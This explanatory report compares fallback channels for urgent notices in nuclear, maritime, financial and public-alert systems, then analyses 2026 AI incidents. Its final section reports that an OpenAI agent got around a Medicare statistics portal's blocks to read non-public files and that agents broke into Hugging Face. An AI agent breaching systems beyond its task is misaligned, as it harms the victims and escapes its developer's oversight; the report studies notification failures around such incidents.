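While CodeRED was down, many local authorities turned to social media, their own websites and visits to people's homes. These made sense as stopgaps, but a social media post won't wake many people at night, and a deputy can visit only a limited number of homes in an hour. For a fast-moving fire, a county would do better to arrange in advance for a neighbouring county or the state to send its alerts using software from a different supplier. Staff at both ends could then practise logging in, using the map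 and sending a test message.

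## How do regulated industries reach the authorities when the usual channel fails?

The gas company can choose how to reach the fire service, but a nuclear plant, a ship or a bank has less freedom because the law specifies whom it must warn and often how quickly. Some of these rules list acceptable fallbacks for when the usual channel is down, while others leave the choice to the operator or to governments.

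### A dedicated line from each reactor

US nuclear plants report emergencies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) over a dedicated telephone system called the Emergency Notification System. Section 50.72 of the federal energy regulations, NRC's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, makes this system the primary path. If it is out of order, the plant must use the commercial telephone service, another dedicated system or any other method that "will ensure that a report is made as soon as practical".

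In 1980 the NRC mentioned only two paths: the dedicated line and, if that failed, an ordinary commercial line. A flood or an earthquake could plausibly cut both. The current rule's open-ended wording obliges the plant to keep trying, perhaps by satellite phone or by a radio message that someone else passes on.

All these fallbacks lead to the same operations centre, so the rule provides several ways to reach it but no second intake point. This works only if somebody there can always answer. The NRC already had a duty officer at the centre 24 hours a day in 1980.

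How quickly the plant must call depends on what has happened.

| Latest time to notify the NRC | Examples of events |
|---|---|
| Immediately after telling state or local agencies, and within one hour | The plant declares an emergency |
| One hour | Operators depart from the plant's technical limits, as the rules allow in an emergency |
| Four hours | The technical limits force a shutdown, or the company plans a press release about a safety event |
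| Eight hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded, or a contaminated person has to go to an outside medical facility |

According to NRC guidance, the agency needs these reports because it may have to act at once to protect the public or may need accurate information to respond to public concern. The second reason seems to explain why press releases are on this list.

Plants notify state and local agencies first because those agencies can evacuate people. Under the NRC's minimum requirements for emergency plans, in Appendix E to the same part of the regulations, a plant must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. It should notify the NRC immediately afterwards, and no later than an hour after the declaration. In all but the mildest class of emergency, the plant must also switch on an automatic data link to the NRC within that hour,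 so that the agency gets readings even if the person on the telephone is too busy to read them out.

The plant must also report within eight hours a major loss of its ability to communicate with the outside world, and the rule lists loss of the Emergency Notification System as an example. The NRC can therefore learn that a plant's primary path is broken before anyone needs it, provided the plant has noticed. Appendix E requires monthly tests of the link, which should catch a break that nobody notices in ordinary use.

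After the first call, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must also keep a line open continuously if the NRC asks. An open line lets the NRC's officer ask questions and makes a broken connection obvious within seconds, but it can occupy someone at the plant for hours.

A related NRC rule, on nuclear material, is slightly stricter about fallbacks. It requires the fallback method to ensure that the operations centre has "received" the report within an hour, whereas section 50.72 requires only that a report is "made". The difference hardly matters on the telephone, since a caller knows whether anyone answered, but it would matter a lot with email, because a plant could make a report that nobody received.

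### From one country to another

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Other countries began to find out two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation. That September, governments adopted the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

Under the convention, a country where an accident happens must "forthwith notify" the IAEA and any countries that the release may physically affect. The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The country must then promptly send any information that could help others limit the harm, such as the likely cause, the size of the release, weather forecasts, radiation measurements and any protective measures. It has to give only the information it has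 at the time and adds more as the emergency develops, so the first notice can go out before the investigation is complete.

The country may notify the others directly or through the IAEA, which must pass the notice on immediately. Suppose each link works 98% of the time. The direct route then fails 2% of the time, and the route through the IAEA, which has two links, fails about 4% of the time. If the routes fail independently, both will fail together less than 0.1% of the time. But the convention requires a country to use only one of them, and both may end at the same desk in the receiving country.

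The convention requires each country to name a point of contact, and these contacts and the IAEA's own must be "available continuously". Countries must promptly report any change in their contact details, and the IAEA maintains and circulates the list of contacts.

Notices go to the IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, which operates around the clock. Its main channel is a protected website, USIE, where official contact points post and read messages. Telephone and fax are the backups, and they are useful even when the website is working because a web notice alone won't alert someone who is asleep.

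The IAEA withholds emergency contact details from the public to keep the channels free for emergencies, which makes it easier to treat every incoming message as urgent.

The IAEA runs an exercise called ConvEx-1 to find out whether the contact points answer. National authorities and the centre have to establish contact within a set time, and they also confirm the registered contact details, because an outdated telephone number disables a path completely. Suppose each country's details change once every three years on average, and nobody reports the changes. About 15% of the entries would be wrong at any given time with an annual check, and about 4% with a check every three months.

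A successful ConvEx-1 shows that the officer on duty can be reached, but not that the government would then act quickly. More demanding exercises cover later steps. ConvEx-2 tests how countries exchange information and arrange assistance. ConvEx-3, the largest, takes place every three to five years, according to the IAEA.

No exercise can show whether a government will decide to send a notice in a real accident. The duty to notify applies only if a release could be significant for safety in another country, and the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it could. That country may judge wrongly or be reluctant to admit the accident. Extra channels don't help with either problem, but radiation monitors in neighbouring countries can help, as Sweden's did in 1986.

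### Two different radio services on every ship

A sinking ship may lose its power, antennas and radio operators within minutes. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea therefore requires ships, before leaving port, to be able to send distress alerts to shore by "at least two separate and independent means, each using a different radiocommunication service". This requirement is in the convention's radio chapter, which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, rewrote in *Resolution MSC.496(105)* (2022). The resolution took effect in January 2024.

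The principle predates the rewrite, since US rules published by the FCC (1996) used the same words. Two identical radios would not satisfy the requirement, even with separate antennas and batteries, because both would use the same service and would fail if the nearest coast station stopped listening on it.

The choice of equipment depends on how far the ship sails from shore.

| Sea area | First means of alerting | Permitted second means |
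|---|---|---|
| Within short-range (VHF) radio coverage of a coast station | VHF radio | Satellite beacon, satellite terminal, long-range radio or, where coast stations cover it, medium-range radio |
| Farther out, within medium-range coverage | Medium-range radio | Satellite beacon, satellite terminal or long-range radio |
| Beyond both, within coverage of the ship's satellite service | Satellite terminal | Satellite beacon, long-range radio or an additional satellite terminal |
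| Everywhere else | Medium- and long-range radio | Satellite beacon |

In the third area, a second satellite terminal adds less diversity than a long-range radio, since both terminals need satellites and a clear view of the sky. But with either backup, every ship must also carry a satellite beacon.

The beacon is probably the most useful fallback because it needs neither the ship's power nor a crew member to activate it. If the ship sinks, the beacon floats free, switches itself on and sends an alert by satellite to a rescue centre. Rescuers need to know whose beacon it is, so governments must make the registration details available to rescue centres 24 hours a day. An annual test checks the beacon's signal, coding and registration.

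IMO also addresses several other causes of failure that the fixed radios share. Ships must have a reserve power supply independent of the engines and the electrical system. It must run the VHF radio and the main longer-range equipment for at least an hour on ships with approved emergency power, and for six hours on those without. The radio controls need lighting that does not depend on the main or emergency supply. On passenger ships, at least one qualified person must handle only communications during a distress incident.

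Passenger ships also need a distress panel where the captain or officer steers the ship. It may have one button for each required radio, or a single button that sends an alert over all of them, which avoids the delay of trying one path after another. The panel must guard against accidental use and show which buttons someone has pressed. Unlike the Washoe County software, it therefore leaves little doubt about what the sender selected, though a lit button doesn't prove that anyone received the alert.

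A distress alert also needs to give the right position. Equipment that can include the position automatically must get it from a navigation receiver. If the receiver fails, the crew must enter the position by hand at least every four hours. A ship travelling at 20 knots can cover 80 nautical miles in that time, so this fallback could leave rescuers with a large area to search.

The chapter also requires ships at sea to keep a continuous watch on the VHF channel for digital distress calls and, depending on their equipment, on other channels. A nearby ship may therefore receive an alert that never reaches the shore. Digital distress calls repeat automatically until a station acknowledges them.

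A ship can miss a warning from shore if the authority sends it over a satellite service the ship doesn't use. An amendment in IMO's *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026) would require governments to send safety broadcasts over all the recognised satellite services operating in their area. It is due to take effect in January 2028.

### A bank that can't reach its supervisor

Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the European Union must report major computer incidents under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Such an incident may disable the equipment the firm would use to report it.

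Several thresholds determine whether an incident is major. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which looks to DORA as a precedent for reporting AI incidents, lists some of them, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* (2025) requires a firm to send the first notice within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A bank that notices a fault at 9 a.m. and classifies it as major at 11 a.m. must report it by 3 p.m. If the bank takes until 7 the next morning to classify the fault, it has only two hours left to report it. The 24-hour limit makes it harder for a firm to gain time by delaying classification.

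Firms send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. The European Commission (2025) explains that these later reports help authorities assess the incident further and decide whether to take supervisory action. The first notice can therefore be fairly short. Firms may give estimates when they lack accurate figures, and can later reclassify an incident that turns out not to have been major.

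*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (European Commission, 2025) requires firms to use the secure electronic channel that their authority provides. A firm that can't use it must inform the authority "through other secure means in agreement with the competent authority". Once the channel works again, the authority may require the firm to resubmit its report through it.

This fallback has two weaknesses. First, the firm needs the authority's agreement but may have no working way to ask. The regulation doesn't require them to agree in advance, though that would be wise. Second, a secure channel may not be independent of the one that failed. Encrypted email is secure, but it is no use if intruders have forced the firm to shut down its network. A telephone number on paper and an agreed way to check the caller's identity would probably work better.

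The reporting template asks for two contact people, each with an email address and a telephone number. That gives the authority four contact details, but all four could depend on the failed network unless the bank includes a number outside that network.

DORA also requires the authority to acknowledge receipt of each notice and report. The template for the intermediate report includes a field for a reference code from the authority, so a bank that still has no code when it fills in the form has reason to ask whether its first notice arrived. But that could be three days later, and the channel rule does not require the bank to follow up on a missing acknowledgement any sooner.

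Firms may outsource their reporting. If a supplier causes an incident that affects several firms in one country, the authority can let it send a single report for all of them, though major banks, trading venues and clearing houses must report individually. A single report saves work, and it is easier to authenticate because the authority already knows the supplier's identity. But the company that failed is then also responsible for sending its customers' reports. If its systems are down, dozens of firms could miss their deadlines together, perhaps without knowing that nobody has reported for them. Each firm therefore needs a way to check that the supplier's report has arrived and to send its own if it hasn't.

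### Outcomes and technologies

The table compares the four sets of rules.

| | US nuclear plants | Nuclear accidents across borders | Ships | EU financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A declared emergency or a listed event | A release that could matter for safety in another country | Distress | A major computer incident |
| Deadline | 15 minutes for state and local authorities; one, four or eight hours for the NRC | "Forthwith" | No fixed time | Four hours after classification and within 24 hours of awareness |
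| Primary path | Emergency Notification System | Direct or through the IAEA | Radio or satellite, depending on the sea area | The authority's secure electronic channel |
| Stated fallback | Commercial telephone, another dedicated system or any other effective method | None in the treaty, though it allows either route | A second, independent means on a different radio service | Other secure means agreed with the authority |
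| Acknowledgement | An NRC officer takes the call | None in the treaty | Digital calls repeat until a station acknowledges them | The authority must acknowledge receipt |
| Testing duty | Monthly tests of the link | None in the treaty; the IAEA runs exercises | Annual beacon test and a check of reserve batteries at least every 12 months | None in the channel rule |

The 1986 Early Notification Convention requires countries to send notices forthwith and keep their contact points available, but lets them choose the means. This is partly why it still works now that secure websites exist. But "forthwith" is hard to enforce, because a government that waits six hours can claim it needed the time to establish the facts.

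The NRC specifies the technology for the primary path, but for the last fallback it specifies only the result that must be achieved. The NRC's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* applies the same primary path to a newer class of licences. Naming the system lets both sides know exactly what to maintain and test. DORA also prescribes the primary path but lets each authority choose the technology. It leaves the fallback for the firm and the authority to agree on.

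The rules for ships combine both approaches. They set a required outcome, two independent ways to call for help, and then specify radios, frequencies and batteries in detail, which can go out of date. According to *What's new with SOLAS 2024?* by DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, the recent rewrite removed requirements for obsolete systems and made others independent of particular service providers.

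Governments may exempt individual ships from some equipment rules, but only if those ships can still perform the required functions. Inspectors can therefore check most ships against an equipment list, while an unusual ship can carry different equipment if it still has two independent ways to raise the alarm.

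## What can extra paths make worse?

With more paths, fewer warnings go missing, but more of those that arrive may be wrong. A backup radio gives a ship's crew a second way to call for help, but also a second way to send a false alarm. The gas company has the same problem, because it can get a text message from a faulty sensor or a radio call from a prankster.

### Missed warnings and false ones

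Suppose the fire service receives leak warnings over two independent paths. When there is a leak, each path fails to deliver the warning 5% of the time. On a night without a leak, each path has a 1% chance of delivering a false warning. The duty officer has to decide in advance whether to evacuate the street when a warning arrives on either path or only when warnings arrive on both.

If he acts on a warning from either path, he misses a leak only when both fail, or 0.25% of the time. But he evacuates needlessly when either path is wrong, on 1.99% of quiet nights (1 − 0.99²). If he waits for both, needless evacuations fall to 0.01%, but he misses 9.75% of leaks (1 − 0.95²). With a third path he can act when any two agree. He then misses a leak only if at least two paths fail:

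3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%

The same formula with 1% in place of 5% gives needless evacuations on 0.03% of quiet nights.

| Rule | Leaks missed | Quiet nights with a needless evacuation | Needless evacuations in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path only | 5% | 1% | About 37 |
| Either of two | 0.25% | 1.99% | About 73 |
| Both of two | 9.75% | 0.01% | About 0.4 |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 0.03% | About 1 |

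The best rule depends on how bad a missed leak is compared with a needless evacuation. If the street has one leak every ten years, acting on either path rather than waiting for both causes about 72 extra evacuations per decade and catches about 0.095 extra leaks. This is worthwhile only if missing a leak is at least 760 times as bad as a needless evacuation, which could well be true of an explosion beside forty houses. If the alternative is to add a third path and act when any two of the three agree, acting on either of two paths is worthwhile only if missing a leak is about 15,000 times as bad. A third path may therefore be worth buying, mainly to reduce needless evacuations.

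Acting on a message from one path makes sense when the danger moves quickly and the response is easy to undo, while waiting for both paths is better when the response is drastic and a delay does little harm. A developer that receives an urgent AI incident notice might preserve its logs after one message but want confirmation before it switches off a service that hospitals use. Requiring messages from two of three paths is a good compromise if the receiver can wait for the second one.

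The officer can also act in stages. When a text message reports a leak, he can send a crew at once and ring the control room while they drive. If the controller knows of no leak, the crew turns round, and the false alarm has caused a short trip instead of an evacuation. If she confirms the leak, the crew is already on its way. If she doesn't answer, evacuating is the safer default, because whatever caused the leak may have cut her line too.

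The figures in the table cover only errors that arise separately on each path. If the controller misreads her screen and sends the same mistaken warning by text and radio, the two messages will match and the officer will evacuate under any of these rules. A second message confirms the first only if it comes from a separate source, such as a resident who smells gas.

### Hawaii's missile alert

On 13 January 2018, an alert on phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii warned of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to seek shelter. There was no missile, but officials took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

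All Hawaii News' *Full report -- FCC preliminary findings on Hawaii false missile alert* (2018) reproduces the investigators' timeline. At 8:05 a.m., during a shift change, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency began an unannounced drill by telephoning the day officers and pretending to be US Pacific Command. The supervisor played a recording that included the words "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE" but also "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". One officer later stated that he had thought the attack was real. He selected the live alert from a menu and clicked "yes" when prompted to confirm. A confirmation prompt can catch an accidental click, but it doesn't help when the sender believes the warning is real.

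McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate on behalf of the FCC that a rule requiring a second person to approve the alert would have stopped it, because the other officers knew it was a drill. The state has since adopted such a rule. It applies the "both of two" rule from the table to people and has the same drawback. If one of the two is away during a real attack, the alert has to wait, so the agency needs a stand-in.

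Stations and mobile carriers passed on the false alert within seconds, and neither system lets them question a message. A few broadcasters didn't relay it because they hadn't set their equipment to forward such alerts automatically. McGinnis understood that this was being fixed. Automatic forwarding will help in a real missile attack, but it will also spread the next false alert to more people.

### Thirty-eight minutes

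The agency knew almost at once that it had made a mistake, but it took 38 minutes to send a correction. It took three minutes to establish that there was no missile, 17 to decide what kind of message to send, four to check this with FEMA and log in, and 14 to write and send the correction, which was about fifteen words long.

Civil Beat's *Tick Tock of Terror* (2018) reports that the state said it sent the correction after getting authorisation from FEMA, while FEMA said Hawaii didn't need any. State officials said the call took about a minute, so it explains little of the delay either way. The larger problem was that nobody had prepared a correction. The checklist for the drill had no step for one, and Governor David Ige said there was no way to broadcast a "false alarm" message, only a manual process, as ABC7 News' *Timeline of trepidation* reported. The FCC later noted that its own rules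 for state alert plans did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

The agency issued a cancellation at about 8:13, but this only stopped the system from sending the alert to phones that had not yet received it, such as those of passengers getting off a plane (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018). People who had already seen the warning got no new message. The agency began telephoning people, but its lines became congested. At 8:20 it posted the cancellation on Facebook and Twitter, where it reached only those who looked there or heard from someone who had.

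A correction therefore needs to reach at least everyone the alert reached. If the gas company warns residents by text message and loudspeaker van, then corrects itself only by text, people who heard only the van may stay out in the cold all night. The sender needs a record of every path that carried the alert, including any fallback used in a hurry.

### The zombie broadcasts

On 11 February 2013, an intruder took control of the alert equipment at KRTV, a television station in Great Falls, Montana. Viewers heard the usual emergency tones, then a voice announcing that the dead were rising from their graves and attacking the living, according to TV Technology's *CAP EAS hack attack*. Other stations broadcast similar warnings. TVNewsCheck's *Zombie EAS Hack Attack Hits TV Stations* reported at least four stations, and a law firm's bulletin, *FCC Issues EAS Security Warning* (2013), reported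 ten in five states.

The intruder probably got in because stations had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. Updated passwords blocked other attempts in the same period, according to MPR News' *Hacked alert systems warn of zombies* (2013). The FCC told stations to change their passwords, update their firewalls and check that no more forged alerts were queued.

A forger didn't need to break into the federal gateway, because anyone who could log in to the station's own box could use it to put a message on air. If receivers will act on a warning from any single path, the weakest path largely determines how easy it is to fool them. Suppose a forger has a 0.1% chance per year of breaking into each of four paths and a 5% chance of breaking into a fifth. The chance of breaking into at least one is 5.4%, compared with 0.4% without the fifth. Improving security on the four strong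 paths would make almost no difference.

Fallbacks are especially likely to be weak, since people seldom use them and may forget that a password for them still exists. Each extra path also gives outsiders another place to read a message, which matters for confidential AI incident notices.

The zombie message was so implausible that most people presumably saw through it, but a forged order to evacuate because of a chemical leak would be harder to dismiss.

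### Checks that travel with the message

The controller already numbers her alerts so that the officer can recognise a repeat. If she uses the same number on every path, it becomes a shared identifier. When her text message and radio call both give the number 117, the officer also knows that the second does not independently confirm the first.

Version numbers help when messages arrive out of order. Suppose the controller first asks for an evacuation of the north side of the street and then, ten minutes later, of both sides. If the first message takes a slow path, it may arrive last, and the officer might think she has changed her mind. If she labels the messages 117.1 and 117.2, he can ignore the older one. The Common Alerting Protocol, the message format that IPAWS uses, takes a similar approach. Each alert has fields for its identifier, the time sent, the message type (such as alert, update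 or cancellation) and any earlier messages it refers to.

A digital signature shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender creates it with a secret key, and receivers check it with a matching public key. Because the signature is part of the message, it works even over a path that the receiver doesn't trust. Someone who controls that path can block the message but can't forge one. However, signatures add another way for true warnings to fail, as FEMA's expired certificate showed in January 2026. They also can't detect honest mistakes, such as Hawaii's false alert, which came from an authorised official and so would have had a valid signature.

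When the warning comes by voice, the officer can hang up and call the gas company on a number from his own printed list. He shouldn't use a number the caller gives him, because a forger would give one he controls. The call takes perhaps a minute, which is another reason to send the crew first.

It is easiest to prepare cancellations in advance. The company can write the text, get it approved and load it into every path, so that the controller only has to add the alert number. Hawaii's agency reported on the day of the false alarm that it had installed a cancellation command it could trigger within seconds. But cancellations need the same checks as alerts, because a forged or mistaken one can be as dangerous as a missed warning, since residents may walk back into the gas.

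All these checks take effort. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) warns that the most dedicated workers will get around safeguards that obstruct their work. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down complicated passwords. If the alert software requires a new twenty-character password every month, the gas company's controller will probably write it on a note and stick it to the screen.

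### Alert fatigue

False warnings also make people less likely to respond to true ones. Under the "either of two" rule, the duty officer would evacuate the street unnecessarily about 73 times in a decade with one real leak. After that many false alarms, many residents would probably not leave when told to.

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about drug interactions and allergies, and studies have found that doctors override between about half and nearly all of these warnings. Many of the warnings are irrelevant to the patient, and a careful doctor would override those too, so the override rates don't prove that doctors have stopped reading the warnings. But when most warnings are irrelevant, doctors can easily dismiss an important one out of habit.

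The evidence from Hawaii is weaker. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) examined 14,530 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction and the 38 minutes after it. Mistrust of the authorities emerged as a theme only in the later period, when some people asked how they could believe the next alert. In *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, Fowlkes (2018) told Congress that the false alarm had damaged the credibility of alerts. But tweets from that morning can't show whether anyone ignored a later warning.

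Extra paths can add to alert fatigue even if every warning is true. If one leak produces a text message, two emails and a telephone call, an officer may start to silence the later ones without looking. If the alerts share an identifier, the officer's phone can group them and still sound an alarm for a new leak.

### Sagan's case against redundancy

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan warned that the extra guards the United States was posting at its nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 2001 could make those facilities less secure. He argued more broadly that redundancy can cause failures that affect several safeguards at once, encourage people to leave the work to others, and tempt organisations to take more risks.

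Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of common failures in aircraft engines. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others fail, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines. If each engine fails 1% of the time, adding a second engine lowers the chance of losing all power from 1% to 0.80%, but adding a third raises it to 1.20%.

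In the beta-factor model, adding a path never does harm, but each new engine in Sagan's example brings its own chance of destroying the others. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006), who thought an earlier article had overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, distinguishes between failures that spread from one component to another and failures with a common external cause. Sagan's warning therefore applies to alert paths mainly where one path can damage another. For example, new alert software might crash the computer that also runs the old program, but a handheld radio with its own battery is unlikely to damage another path.

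Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009), in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures*, also replied to this line of criticism. They calculated how the benefit of redundancy depends on the number of components, their cost and how often they fail from a shared cause. They concluded that "general unqualified criticism of redundancy is misguided" and that engineers would do better to find and reduce the shared causes.

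Sagan's point about leaving the work to others applies to people rather than machines, since a radio works the same whether or not it has a backup. In one of his cases, also discussed in Carroll's *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (2004), two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the helicopters were but couldn't see them clearly. He said only that he saw two helicopters, and each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down.

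In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that this can happen but questioned the size of the effect. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

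| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 per extra guard | Multiply by 0.95 per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three versions assume some shirking, but a large team is useless only in the first. Bunn noted that nobody had public data to choose between them, and recommended using exercises to find out. He added that a larger team can do things a small one can't, such as requiring two people for every critical task. The gas company could run such an exercise by sending some test alerts to one officer and others to three, then comparing how quickly somebody takes charge.

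A task can easily go unsupervised when two people both seem to be responsible for it, as happened in Hawaii. At the shift change, the day supervisor assumed that the night supervisor would run the drill with the night shift, so nobody supervised the day officers who took part. This was a misunderstanding rather than laziness, and a written handover would probably have prevented it.

Sagan's example of extra risk-taking is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after both rubber seals in a booster joint failed in the cold. Managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. They had not considered that the cold might stiffen both seals. Sagan's reading is disputed. The official inquiry gave more weight to pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan gave more weight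 to an engineering culture that had come to accept the risk.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested all three of Sagan's mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guarded facility. Common failures, meaning guards who secretly worked for the attackers, made security worse as the force grew. Shirking alone wasted effort without making security worse, but it aggravated the infiltration. Extra risk-taking alone didn't backfire either, but it brought the facility to a point where a common failure could easily affect it. When the simulation combined risk-taking with infiltration, however, the risk-taking lessened the effect of infiltration, because managers cut back risky work once they saw security fall. Security recovered when managers' ability to supervise the guards grew along with the force. Ghaffarzadegan had to make up the strength of each effect, so these results show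 what could happen but not how often.

Extra risk-taking would have to be severe to cancel the whole benefit of a second alert path. If the gas company neglected two independent paths until each failed 22% of the time, both would fail together about 5% of the time, the same failure rate as one well-kept path. Smaller lapses are more likely, such as leaving a broken radio unrepaired for months because the text messages still work. The company can guard against this by giving the fallback the same repair deadline as the primary path.

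## How did urgent notices about AI incidents travel in 2026?

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took days or weeks to find out what its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had done. A gas company's controller, by contrast, can learn of a leak within minutes and knows whom to call. In June, an agent broke into an Australian government website, and OpenAI eventually had to warn the victim. In July, a group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did but didn't know whom to warn.

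### An email at 2.42 a.m.

Services Australia, a government agency, runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare and a website where researchers can look up Medicare statistics. For an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent got around the site's blocks and read files that were not public.

On 23 November, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age, an Australian technology news site, used them to reconstruct what happened. The table gives the main steps in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

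| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff find the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | Staff start checking whether the vulnerability is real |
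| 15 September | They confirm it, tell the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26 p.m. and take the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 16 September | The directorate, Australia's digital intelligence agency, contacts OpenAI's Australian team |
| 17 September | Services Australia briefs Gallagher's advisers |
| 19 September | Gallagher's team tells the Prime Minister's office |

Earlier accounts, such as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, give the US date of the breach, 18 June. It was already 19 June in Australia. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the US date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The gap was 83 days in Australian time.

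In the email, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" and explained that one of its models had used it to read some program files and settings. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had seen personal information or kept any access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It was 9.42 on a Wednesday morning for OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.

### Where the 92 days went

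News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Prime Minister's office. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI documented the breach and another 29 before it sent the email. The last nine passed inside the Australian government.

A second path would not have helped for the first 54 days, because nobody had a warning to send. The government's systems had missed the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. OpenAI found it only in a review of its agents' past activity, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on such reviews and using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data.

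For the next 29 days, OpenAI had a warning but didn't send it. The delay may have been longer, since the documents show that the company had recorded the breach by 12 August but not when it first noticed it. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI could have sent a short first notice in August and the details later. The nuclear accident convention sets out the same approach for governments. Checking first has some merit, because a mistaken notice wastes the recipient's time and a vague one is hard to act on. But the checks can be quick. Services Australia began its own on a Monday and confirmed the vulnerability by Tuesday, although its job was easier because OpenAI's email told it what to look for.

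Kwon later agreed. He told the inquiry that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed the affected organisations much sooner. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also said the company needed to use "all the right channels", so that notices would reach several parts of a government.

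### What a second path could have changed

The email went unread for 35 and a half hours. According to Tom's Hardware, Gallagher admitted that the agency could handle the inbox better, since staff checked it only "once a day" and it attracted hoaxes. This part of the delay would have been the easiest to remove with a second delivery path. The Cyber Security Operation Centre is open around the clock, and its analysts worked on the case overnight on 14 September, so a telephone call to the centre on the 10th would probably have been answered.

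A call might also have saved some of the time the agency spent on validation. An inbox open to anyone will get hoaxes, and an email claiming that a famous company's AI has broken into a government server could easily look like one. OpenAI had a team in Australia that could have called the agency and given it a number to check. The first recorded contact after the email came six days later, when the signals directorate contacted that team. The timeline includes no attempt by OpenAI to check whether anyone had read its email.

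OpenAI's choice of inbox was consistent with usual practice in software security. In its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, OpenAI promises to keep its first reports of software flaws private and generally to respect the recipient's own process for receiving them. Someone who finds a flaw in a government website is supposed to write to the address the agency provides. But OpenAI was also reporting that its own agent had exploited the flaw, and the address was a poor choice for that. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about both the delay and the manner of the notification, and ITPro points out that OpenAI wrote to a public mailbox rather than contacting the government directly.

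After the agency confirmed the flaw, the news still took about four days to be passed up through one office after another. The US government's CRITIC system avoided this by sending urgent intelligence to a fixed list of agencies at once. Services Australia seems to have had no such list for AI incidents. On the afternoon of Saturday 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted the agency's security chief, Garrett McDonald, to ask whether he had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing the problem. The staffer suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

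Even a perfect second path would have saved little of the total delay. If OpenAI had also reached the signals directorate when it sent the email, the directorate would have known 83 days after the breach instead of 88, and the Prime Minister's office could have known after 83 days instead of 92. If OpenAI had instead written to the same neglected inbox on 12 August, and the government had again taken nine days, the Prime Minister's office would have heard on 21 August, 63 days after the breach. Sending the notice promptly would therefore have saved about three times as many days as sending it by a better route.

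These proportions depend on how long the breach went unnoticed. If a developer sees within an hour that its agent is inside a hospital's network, an inbox that nobody reads for 35 hours accounts for nearly the whole delay. The Medicare portal also stayed online, with the flaw in it, for more than five and a half days after OpenAI's email, when anyone else who found the flaw could have used it.

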